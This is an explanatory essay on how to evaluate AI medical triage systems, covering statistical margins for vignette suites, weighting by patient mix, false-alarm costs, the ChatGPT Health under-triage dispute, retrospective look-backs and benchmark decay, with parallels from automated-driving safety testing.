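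The margin also leaves out marking errors. Arawjo found that statistical tests on an AI marker's raw scores can produce false findings even when the marker agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting for this with a sample of human marks. In a stratum of 50 heart attack cases, doctors can mark every answer themselves.

### Sixteen versions of one vignette

Writing new versions of a vignette takes much less work than finding new patients, so suites often contain many versions of each vignette. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from 60 vignettes with 16 versions each. But a model that misses a heart attack in one version will probably miss it in most of the others, so 16 versions of one patient provide less evidence than 16 different patients would.

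The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. Let each answer have variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between answers to two versions of the same vignette. If the *m* answers were independent, their average would have variance *v* ÷ *m*. With correlated answers, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of *rv* to the variance of the total, so the variance of the average is

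(*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*) ÷ *m*² = (*v* ÷ *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repetition multiplies the variance. With 16 versions and an assumed correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13. Dividing 960 by 13 gives about 74, so the responses carry roughly as much information as 74 independent ones, barely more than one version of each of the 60 vignettes would provide. An analyst who treats all 960 as independent will report a margin 3.6 times too narrow, because the margin grows with the square root of the design effect.

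The right correlation depends on the model and the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports 0.74 for a small language model answering variants of school maths problems, which is close to the assumed 0.8. For coding tasks taken from the same software project, the typical figure was only about 0.04. Clinical vignettes that differ in one detail seem more like the maths variants, but evaluators shouldn't assume they are. They can estimate the correlation from earlier models' results on the same suite. If there are no such results, Qiu recommends a pilot with several versions of at least 15 different problems.

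Qiu also tested the effect of ignoring the problem. In repeated draws of 100 maths problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score only about half the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect largely fixed this.

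These errors are common. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one widely used reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct margins are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Miller recommends stating the number of independent groups next to the number of questions, which is easy to do (for a medical suite, "60 vignettes, 960 responses"). Stating both is especially important within strata, because a stratum with 64 responses may contain only four vignettes.

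The extra versions add little to an estimate of sensitivity, but they are still useful for controlled edits, such as changing only the patient's sex.

### Matching the expected mix of patients

Some kinds of heart attack are so rare that a suite with a realistic mix would contain too few to score. Suppose the 35% of heart attacks without chest pain consist of 15% in pattern 1 (suggestive features only), 10% in pattern 2 (suggestive and uncommon features), and 10% in patterns 3 and 4 (uncommon features, with or without chameleon ones). The invented model recognises 80%, 70% and 55% of these groups respectively, which still averages 70%. In a suite of 400 heart attacks with this mix, patterns 3 and 4 would have 40 cases and a margin of about 15 points. If the evaluator instead collects 100 cases with chest pain and 100 from each of the other three groups, the margin for patterns 3 and 4 falls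 to 10 points.

The plain average of the new suite is 75.8%, which describes no real population because three-quarters of the cases lack chest pain. To get a meaningful overall figure, the evaluator multiplies each stratum's sensitivity by its expected share of patients:

0.65 × 98% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.10 × 70% + 0.10 × 55% = 88.2%.

Here oversampling even reduces the overall figure's margin of error, from 2.8 points to 2.5. The model recognises nearly every heart attack with chest pain, so extra cases of that kind add little information.

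But the expected mix is uncertain. If only 13% of heart attacks lack chest pain, as in the Augsburg registry, the same model's overall sensitivity is 94.4%. Developers should publish the result for each stratum so that a hospital can weight the results by its own mix.

Differences in the mix of symptoms between groups can also look like unequal treatment. In the US registry, 42.0% of women and 30.7% of men had no chest pain. A model with a sensitivity of 98% for patients with chest pain and 70% for those without would therefore recognise 86.2% of the women's heart attacks and 89.4% of the men's, even if it made no use of sex. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights one group to match another's mix before comparing them, which would remove the three-point gap in this example. The model would still miss a larger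 share of the women's heart attacks, so a hospital would want both the original and the reweighted figures.

### Average, worst-stratum and harm-weighted scores

A hospital can use the weighted average for planning, to estimate how many heart attacks the model will recognise. But the average can hide a serious decline for some patients. Suppose an update raises the invented model's sensitivity from 98% to 100% for patients with chest pain but lowers it from 55% to 45% for patterns 3 and 4. The average rises from 88.2% to 88.5%, so a developer who looks only at the average will release the update.

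Reporting the score for the worst stratum would prevent this, because that score would fall by ten points. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on AI-generated survey respondents, recommends reporting the worst group's score alongside the average because an error is most likely to harm that group. This argument applies at least as strongly to patients.

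The lowest score among strata partly reflects chance. If a model's true sensitivity were 70% in each of six strata, with 20 cases per stratum, the lowest of the six scores would average about 57%. Smaller strata widen this gap, and dividing patients by several characteristics at once produces many small strata. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size. The evaluator should set one before testing and report the worst stratum's uncertainty interval along with its score.

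A harm-weighted score counts some misses as worse than others. Suppose that a panel judges a missed heart attack without chest pain to be twice as harmful, perhaps because the patient is less likely to come back in time. The score is then

1 − (0.65 × 1 × 2% + 0.35 × 2 × 30%) ÷ (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2) = 83.5%.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts assessed 4,249 options for managing patients in primary care cases sent to specialists. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Sending the 78-year-old woman home without a troponin test would be such an omission.

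The weights are still opinions, and they are easy to get wrong. A missed diagnosis does harm only to the extent that treatment would have helped. Patients without chest pain died about two and a half times as often as others in the older US registry study, but that ratio doesn't measure the harm of missing their diagnoses. It therefore seems best to report the average score and the worst stratum's score first, and to publish a harm-weighted score only with its weights.

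### How many people a model flags

Harmless cases expose a model that sends everyone to hospital, but even a low rate of false alarms can affect a lot of people.

The Kaiser Permanente look-forward provides realistic numbers, with 325,088 discharges for chest pain or breathlessness followed by 508 heart attack admissions within 30 days. Suppose the invented model had reviewed each patient before discharge, flagging 10% of the discharges and catching 80% of the later heart attacks. The 80% is lower than the model's overall 88.2% because it might do worse on patients whom doctors had already decided to send home.

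| | Heart attack within 30 days | No heart attack recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 406 | 32,103 | 32,509 |
| Not flagged | 102 | 292,477 | 292,579 |
| Total | 508 | 324,580 | 325,088 |

The model flags about 32,500 people to find 406 heart attacks, or one for every 80 people flagged. That is an improvement on the rate of one in 640 among all discharges, and the rate among people it doesn't flag is only about one in 2,900. But 79 of every 80 alarms are false. This would not show up in a test suite with equal numbers of heart attacks and harmless cases, where 89% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

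Whether one in 80 is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Over the nine years of data, the model would have flagged about ten patients a day across the health system. A repeat troponin test before they leave, or a phone call the next morning, might well be justified, but sending all ten for catheterisation would not be.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend making this judgement explicit with a decision threshold, *t*, the lowest risk at which a patient should get the follow-up. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. They then calculate

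net benefit = (true cases flagged − false alarms × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ all patients.

If doctors would make a phone call when the risk of a heart attack is 0.5%, they accept up to 199 false alarms for each heart attack found. The invented model's 32,103 false alarms then cancel out about 161 of the 406 heart attacks it found, leaving a net gain of 245. At a threshold of 2%, the false alarms cancel out about 655 heart attacks, more than the model found, so using it is worse than flagging nobody. To justify a test at 2%, roughly the guideline threshold mentioned earlier, a developer would need a model that flags fewer people.

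The counts are approximate. Some of the 508 heart attacks will have begun weeks after the visit, so no test that day could have found them. Like a look-back, the data also leave out heart attacks in patients who died at home.

Evaluations should always report sensitivity together with the rate of false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues also reject minimum targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the number of false alarms needed to reach the target depends on the model and on how common the disease is. An evaluator needs many harmless cases to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If the model flags 10 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. At those rates, the model would raise between 18,000 and 57,000 false alarms in the Kaiser Permanente data. Some of the harmless cases should be ordinary patients chosen at random, since vignettes written to resemble heart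 attacks will probably produce more false alarms than real patients.

### A sample results table

The invented model's results could look like this. Each case is a different patient, and the evaluator fixed the strata before testing.

| Stratum | Expected share of heart attacks | Heart attacks flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Harmless cases flagged | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
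| Chest pain | 65% | 98 of 100 | 98% (93–99%) | 24 of 200 | 12% (8–17%) |
| No chest pain, pattern 1 | 15% | 80 of 100 | 80% (71–87%) | 20 of 200 | 10% (7–15%) |
| No chest pain, pattern 2 | 10% | 70 of 100 | 70% (60–78%) | 14 of 200 | 7% (4–11%) |
| No chest pain, patterns 3 and 4 (worst stratum) | 10% | 55 of 100 | 55% (45–64%) | 8 of 200 | 4% (2–8%) |
| Overall, weighted | 100% | | 88.2% (86–91%) | | Needs its own weights |

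The harmless cases in each row have symptoms like those of the heart attacks in the same row. The overall false alarm rate needs separate weights because people without heart attacks have a different mix of symptoms.

Identifying the model's problem requires both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. In patterns 3 and 4, the model misses the most heart attacks but also raises the fewest false alarms, so its cut-off for flagging a heart attack may be too high for these patients, and lowering it might help. If the model had missed 45% of the heart attacks and also flagged 30% of the harmless cases, it would be bad at telling the two apart, and changing the cut-off would only trade one kind of error for the other.

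Reporting the counts prevents anyone from presenting 16 versions of a vignette as 16 patients, and reporting the intervals helps keep readers from overinterpreting small gaps. For example, patterns 1 and 2 differ by ten points, but their intervals overlap, and a direct comparison would not be statistically significant.

Fixing the strata in advance guards against mistaking luck for a real difference, an error that no reader could detect from the table. An evaluator who tries enough ways of dividing the cases will find a group with a terrible or excellent score by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies a Bonferroni correction, which in this example would lower the significance level for each comparison to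 0.25%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison the evaluator ran, including those left out of the final report.

Groups discovered after the evaluation can still be important. If the model missed five of the six women who blamed a stomach bug, the evaluator should report this as a lead and test the model on at least 50 new cases of the same kind.

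## Checking whether test results hold in real use

Even a test suite with enough cases in every stratum measures only how a model answers written cases. People who consult a chatbot at home leave things out, may or may not answer its follow-up questions, and decide for themselves what to do. The best-known dispute over how much this matters is about ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026.

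*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. They wrote each one twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They then made 16 versions of each vignette by varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance.

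Three physicians independently set the correct urgency on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The 52% covers only the vignettes where the emergency department was the only correct answer.

### The four vignettes behind the 52%

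There were four such vignettes, describing only two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis. After peer reviewers questioned the small number, the researchers added four textbook emergencies. The table, from the study's supplementary information, shows how often ChatGPT Health recommended care less urgent than an emergency department.

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
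|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first two rows give an error rate of 33 of 64, or 52%. Including the textbook emergencies lowers it to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

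The errors are still worrying. The man with asthma had used his inhaler four times, and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanations sometimes mentioned the carbon dioxide but then called his ability to speak in full sentences reassuring. The contrast with the textbook emergencies also fits the pattern in doctors' errors, although two patients are too few to establish it.

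An audit would also have found that none of the study's scenarios has a heart attack as its diagnosis. The closest is new chest pain on exertion, which the physicians thought called for an appointment within 24–48 hours. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about how ChatGPT Health would have advised the 78-year-old woman.

The product also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home. It did so in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, and never sent these patients to an emergency department. It over-triaged in 34% of responses when normal test results were included and 95% when they were not. In vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend or relative made a misleading remark.

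The researchers also tested whether a banner for a suicide crisis line appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. It appeared in at least one response for only four of 14 vignettes. A 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills got the banner in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when he also mentioned normal blood tests. This difference was probably unintended, and finding it required comparing versions of the case that differed only in the test results.

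### Fixed answers and single messages

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more information.

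A peer reviewer had made a similar objection and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed fixed wording to isolate the effect of each change. They also argued that real messages would be less complete than their vignettes, so the model was unlikely to perform better in real use. That is plausible, but in a real conversation the model can also ask for missing information.

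Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by running the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and also rewrote each vignette as a patient might type it, keeping the facts the same. The models answered the rewritten messages either in their own words or with a single letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. The next table shows how many responses recommended going to an emergency department immediately.

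| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

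Where the table gives two numbers, the two judges disagreed. The judges put all the free answers that counted as under-triage in the "24–48 hours" category, but the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models also said to check glucose and ketones at once and go to an emergency department if the levels were high. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "24–48 hours". An evaluator should add a same-day level.

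These results give OpenAI's objection some support, since the format can change the measured rate a great deal. But free answers did worse on these vignettes, while they did better on an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves. In that case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. It would be hard to predict another model's behavior from either result.

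Physicians also disagreed about the correct answer. The one who checked a sample of the responses did not think the asthma patient with only symptoms clearly needed an emergency department. One physician's opinion doesn't overturn the judgement of three, but so much of the 52% depends on asthma that the suite should record the case as disputed.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on the effect of answer format, from 527 cases with one clear answer. All 12 models under-triaged more often in conversational answers than when choosing a letter, and over-triaged less often. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7% to 26%, and GPT-5.4's from 9% to 18%. In emergencies, a common fault was to open with mild advice, such as calling a doctor, and list the reasons to go to hospital further down, where a frightened person may not read them. The exact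 rates are uncertain because a language model judged the conversational answers, and two researchers who judged a sample by hand agreed only 73% of the time.

An evaluator should test both formats and let the model ask questions before scoring its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance. In their test, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and nobody has scored the advice those models would have given after the patient replied.

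### How later models score

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. AcuityBench tested GPT-5-mini on its own. When the eight proprietary models answered by choosing a letter, GPT-5-mini had the highest under-triage rate, at 16.5%, and the lowest over-triage rate. This suggests that the model did tend to give less urgent advice, whatever the faults of the four vignettes.

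OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those of older models and other physicians, and that they found it missed warning signs or a need for referral less often. The physicians judged the answers and did not track what happened to any patients.

Outside tests of GPT-5.5 give mixed results. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), the model under-triaged 20.7% of cases without the benchmark's prompt and 4.4% with it. It over-triaged about a third of cases either way. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers breathing problems, the model under-triaged seven of 150 cases, including four of the 50 high-risk ones. These rates come from different cases and scales, so they can't show how much the product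 has improved since January. Measuring that would require running the old and new versions on the same cases.

Some newer models may also give a useful warning when they are wrong. *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive test built from hospital records, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient. A product could pass low-confidence conversations to a nurse. By contrast, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

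### Studies with real users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time and that 43% chose the right next step. Two people described the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot sent one, who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", to an emergency department. It told the other, who left that phrase out, to take aspirin and stay at home.

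OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them differently. But the two headache messages show that the same case can fall into different strata depending on what the user types, so a suite needs several people's descriptions of the same illness.

*SymptomAI*, whose conversations proved harder for Gemini than written vignettes, avoids the problem of acting because its participants described their own symptoms. It enrolled 40,000 Fitbit users and randomly assigned each to one of several versions of an AI agent. Participants who had not yet seen a doctor received a message two weeks later asking for their diagnosis. This is a simple look-forward, though it relies on people replying and on their doctors being right.

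Larger trials don't necessarily measure health outcomes. Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two agents that help people prepare for an appointment, in a study offered to 5,960 American adults. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers could not show whether their doctors missed fewer diagnoses.

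There is less evidence about patients after deployment. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that under-triage rates varied from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined under-triage differently. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In the study with the highest rate, researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no harm. If those 21 were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with harm in about 13% of such assessments. The lack of reported harm is mildly reassuring, but these studies were too small to rule out rare missed emergencies.

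### A look-back for an AI product

Developers can monitor conversations without knowing what happened to the patient, but this finds only certain errors. OpenAI says automated checks on live health conversations flagged 71% fewer responses for possible factual errors than two months earlier. If ChatGPT told the 78-year-old woman to rest and drink fluids, every statement in its answer could be true, and only her later hospital record would show that it had missed a heart attack.

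Lawsuits reveal some of these cases. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit accusing OpenAI of failing to protect people who ask for health advice. But lawsuits against AI companies will probably have the same gaps as malpractice claims. A developer who wants to count misses needs a look-back, which works much as it does in hospitals.

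Suppose a health system offers its patients an AI adviser, and 1,000 of its users are admitted to hospital with a heart attack in one year.

1. Find each patient's conversations in the seven days before the heart attack admission. Include the day of admission, because many people will ask for advice within hours of their first symptom, but use the recorded times to remove conversations that began after they reached hospital.

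2. Sort the patients by the last advice they received before going to hospital, either emergency care now or something less urgent. Count each patient once, and record which version of the model gave the advice.

3. Estimate how many would have consulted the adviser that week anyway. The same patients' earlier conversations are a poor guide if use of the product is growing quickly, so compare them with similar users in the same calendar week.

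4. Subtract the expected number from the observed number. The table shows a possible result.

| Last advice | Patients observed | Patients expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 160 | 10 | 150 |
| Something less urgent | 90 | 50 | 40 |

5. Have clinicians read all 90 conversations that ended in less urgent advice, since the subtraction can't identify the 40. Mix in conversations with users who stayed well, to limit hindsight. The clinicians should decide whether the heart attack had probably begun, and whether the adviser already knew enough to recommend emergency care or should have asked another question.

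6. Turn the confirmed misses into test cases. Keep the user's first message in its original words, apart from identifying details, and list the facts that emerged later, so that a simulated patient can answer a new model's questions. Then code the presentation and write a harmless pair.

The excess also gives a rough estimate of sensitivity in real use:

150 ÷ (150 + 40) = 79%.

The invented model had a sensitivity of 88.2% in the test suite, so it might seem to have deteriorated. But people with crushing chest pain may call an ambulance instead of typing a message, which would leave the adviser with more of the atypical cases. If 67% of users having a heart attack had no chest pain, the sensitivities from the suite would predict

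0.33 × 98% + 0.67 × 70% = 79%.

A model's overall results can differ between the test and real use because the mix of patients is different, even if it performs the same within each stratum. The developer should therefore compare the results stratum by stratum before looking for a fault in the model.

Testing only on the confirmed misses also favours the new version, because the current version has already failed every one of them. The current version's answers vary from run to run, so even an identical version would probably get some right the second time. The developer should rerun the current version alongside the new one and add heart attacks that the current version recognised.

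### Consent, missing records and ignored advice

Users have to agree before a developer links their conversations to hospital records. The developer should ask when they start using the product, since someone who later dies can't give permission. It should ask separately for permission to reuse a conversation as a test case, because other people will read the test case. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer should report the share who agreed and compare the two groups' ages and symptoms as far as privacy rules allow.

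A health system can search its own records, but a general chatbot usually has none. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a feature that could help by letting users upload theirs. But those users are unlikely to be typical, and their records may stop before the emergency. Even a health system will lose track of patients who go to another hospital.

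Some users never return to the product, and they may have recovered, died or lost interest. Suppose a developer sends a follow-up message to 1,000 people who received less urgent advice, and seven of the 700 who reply report a heart attack. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.7%, if none of the other 300 had one, to 30.7%, if all of them did. The upper figure is implausibly high, but the developer can't rule out a rate several times the lower one from the replies alone. Checking death records and telephoning a random sample of the 300 would narrow the range much more than sending the message to another thousand people.

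Users also ignore advice. In one study in the systematic review, 53% of the patients whom an AI tool classed as emergencies had no emergency visit within 48 hours, though some may have gone to a hospital that the records didn't cover. If the adviser tells the woman to call an ambulance and she goes to bed, the model was right but the product failed to help her, and the wording of the advice may need to change. If it tells her to rest and her daughter drives her to hospital anyway, the model missed a heart attack even though she came to no harm. The developer should record the advice and the user's decision separately, or the missed heart attack will look like a success.

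### How a suite goes out of date

A test suite can become less informative even if nobody edits it. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their vignettes and the model's responses, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to check the work. AcuityBench now contains all 78 vignettes, including those added after review. Any model trained since then may have seen them, so a high score on these cases is now weaker evidence of safety.

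Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, responded to a study in which general models outscored specialist ones. The company argued that the general models had already seen the questions and answers. A company that did badly on a test has a motive to say so, but an evaluator can check for a leak by comparing scores on old cases with scores on new ones from the same stratum.

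Scores can also rise because developers tune a model to the test, even if the model is never trained on the cases. If a team tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck. Reading the failures and correcting them one at a time can also inflate the score, though more slowly. For example, after such a correction, a model may react to the words "stomach bug" but still miss a heart attack in someone who blames a bad oyster.

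When the mix of users changes, a test suite's scores can stay accurate for each stratum while the weighted average becomes wrong. OpenAI said in early 2026 that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health. By June, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. People who join later may be older, write in other languages or share more test results.

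| Problem | Signs to look for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked cases | Higher scores on old cases than on new ones, or a model that can complete a case from its first lines | Retire the cases and replace them |
| Tuning to the test | Scores rise on the suite but not in the look-back, or fall when someone rewords a case | Restrict access to the cases and write new ones from different patients |
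| New kinds of user | Changes in age, language, message length or the share of users who mention chest pain | Recalculate the weights and add missing strata |

A small leak is hard to detect. With 100 old and 100 new cases, an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the two scores are about 16 points apart, such as 86% and 70%. Replacing cases on a schedule is therefore safer than waiting for proof that they have leaked. For a hidden set of 100 heart attacks without chest pain, the schedule could be as follows.

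| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before each release | Run the old and new versions once on the hidden set. Give the developers the score for each stratum, but not the cases |
| Every three months | Add 25 new heart attacks and their harmless pairs, and move the 25 oldest to a public practice set. Check whether the mix of users has changed |
| Every year | Repeat the look-back, update the weights, and check the correct answers against current medical definitions |
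| Immediately | Remove any hidden case that someone publishes, uses in training or discusses with the developers |

This replaces the whole hidden set within a year. The invented look-back would supply at most about ten confirmed misses every three months, so the other cases would have to come from hospital records or other services. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to produce cases from triage data collected by Germany's medical on-call service. Its vignettes cover only people who contacted the service and only symptoms on predefined lists. A heart attack felt as an odd sensation in the throat could easily be missing, so an evaluator should audit new cases the same way as the original suite.

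Testing can also expose hidden cases, because an evaluator who runs a company's model over the internet sends the company the full text of every case. The company should agree in writing not to store the cases or train on them. If it won't, the evaluator should treat the cases as public after the first run.

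## Applying the method outside medicine

The look-back for heart attacks depends on four conditions that may not hold in other fields. A missed heart attack often becomes visible later, and linked records connect it to the first visit. Ordinary visits provide an expected rate for comparison. The troponin test gives a correct answer that doesn't depend on the first doctor's judgment.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
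|---|---|
| The failure later becomes visible | Missed cases never enter the count |
| A record links the failure to the first encounter | Nobody can tell what the system knew at the time, so the failure can't become a fair test case |
| There is an expected rate to compare with | Coincidences look like misses |
| The correct answer is independent of the first decision | A system can score well by repeating the earlier decision-maker's mistakes |

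Medicine itself meets these conditions only in part, since some patients die at home and others never have the test.

### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Automated driving meets most of the conditions, and it already has a standard that covers hazards nobody has found yet. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with dangers that arise when no part has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise a traffic cone.

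Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: engineers know that the car reacts late to cones | Area 1: tests show that the car stops in time when the one ahead brakes |
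| Unknown | Area 3: nobody has noticed that the car ignores hand signals at dusk | Area 4: nobody has tested the car with a line of horses, but it would wait for them |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves between areas. When a simulation reveals an unexpected failure, engineers have found an Area 3 scenario. It moves to Area 2 because they now know about it, and they can move it to Area 1 once they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A missed heart attack follows a similar path if an evaluator finds it in a chart, adds it to a test suite and confirms that the next model recognises it.

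Nobody can list the scenarios still in Area 3. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must still show that the remaining risk from them meets a defined criterion, and must monitor the vehicles in use. By the rule of three, if a fleet drives 3 million miles without encountering a new hazardous scenario, the highest plausible rate of such scenarios is about one per million miles.

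That limit applies only if future driving resembles those 3 million miles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo prepared to expand its driverless taxi service from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Its vehicles met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and large crowds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Waymo's engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. An evaluator would similarly need to repeat the audit before a medical system is offered to an older population.

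### Crash records as look-back data

A crash is usually easy to notice, and a driverless car's recordings show the seconds before it. Records of human drivers' crashes are less complete. According to Waymo's 2022 paper, police-based databases leave out some collisions and lack detail about how vehicles moved before impact. Waymo's engineers therefore also use studies that filmed people's everyday driving and captured near-crashes. Medicine has no good equivalent, because a patient who recovers at home from an unrecognised heart attack leaves no such recording.

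In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used these records to build more than 4,000 test scenarios, called nuCrash. They began with 1,000 recordings of ordinary city driving, each 20 seconds long. For each scene, an AI model picked a nearby vehicle that could plausibly cause trouble. Software then searched a library of real crashes and near-crashes for a similar situation and adapted the other driver's movements to the new road. The researchers also used US government statistics on 16 types of crash to keep the mix of scenarios realistic.

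They then tested five planners, the programs that decide where a car goes next. The normalised gap between the best and worst planners was 0.08 on ordinary driving and 0.58 on nuCrash. Routine driving hid most of the differences between them, as tidy test cases can in medicine.

A wider gap doesn't prove that nuCrash predicts which planner would crash least on real roads. The generated scenarios also differ from real crashes. Emergency reactions such as hard braking take up 22% of the sequence in generated crashes, compared with 32% in real ones. Lane changes are too common in the generated scenarios because the original recordings contain many of them. The library also comes from human drivers, so it includes few clues to mistakes that only a machine would make.

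Crash reports about automated vehicles come closer to those mistakes. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They removed those with a censored description, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce these easily.

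The type of road, the two vehicles' movements and the presence of roadworks combined to give 25 possible kinds of scenario, and 14 of them appeared in the data. One kind, in which both vehicles went straight through an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Parashar and Fan grouped the records into 20 clusters and used a language model to write one test for each, which kept rare kinds of crash from being lost among the common ones. Seventeen of the 20 tests matched the intended road, movements and roadworks.

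Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, but the simple driving program in the study often hit the cones in those tests. A test set with the same mix as the records would have had few chances to show this weakness. The cut from 1,911 crashes to 235 is more worrying, because it removed 88% of the crashes due to the simulator's limits, including any in which a car was reversing. An evaluator should list these exclusions as empty cells in the audit, since a developer may otherwise assume that the suite covers every kind of crash on record.

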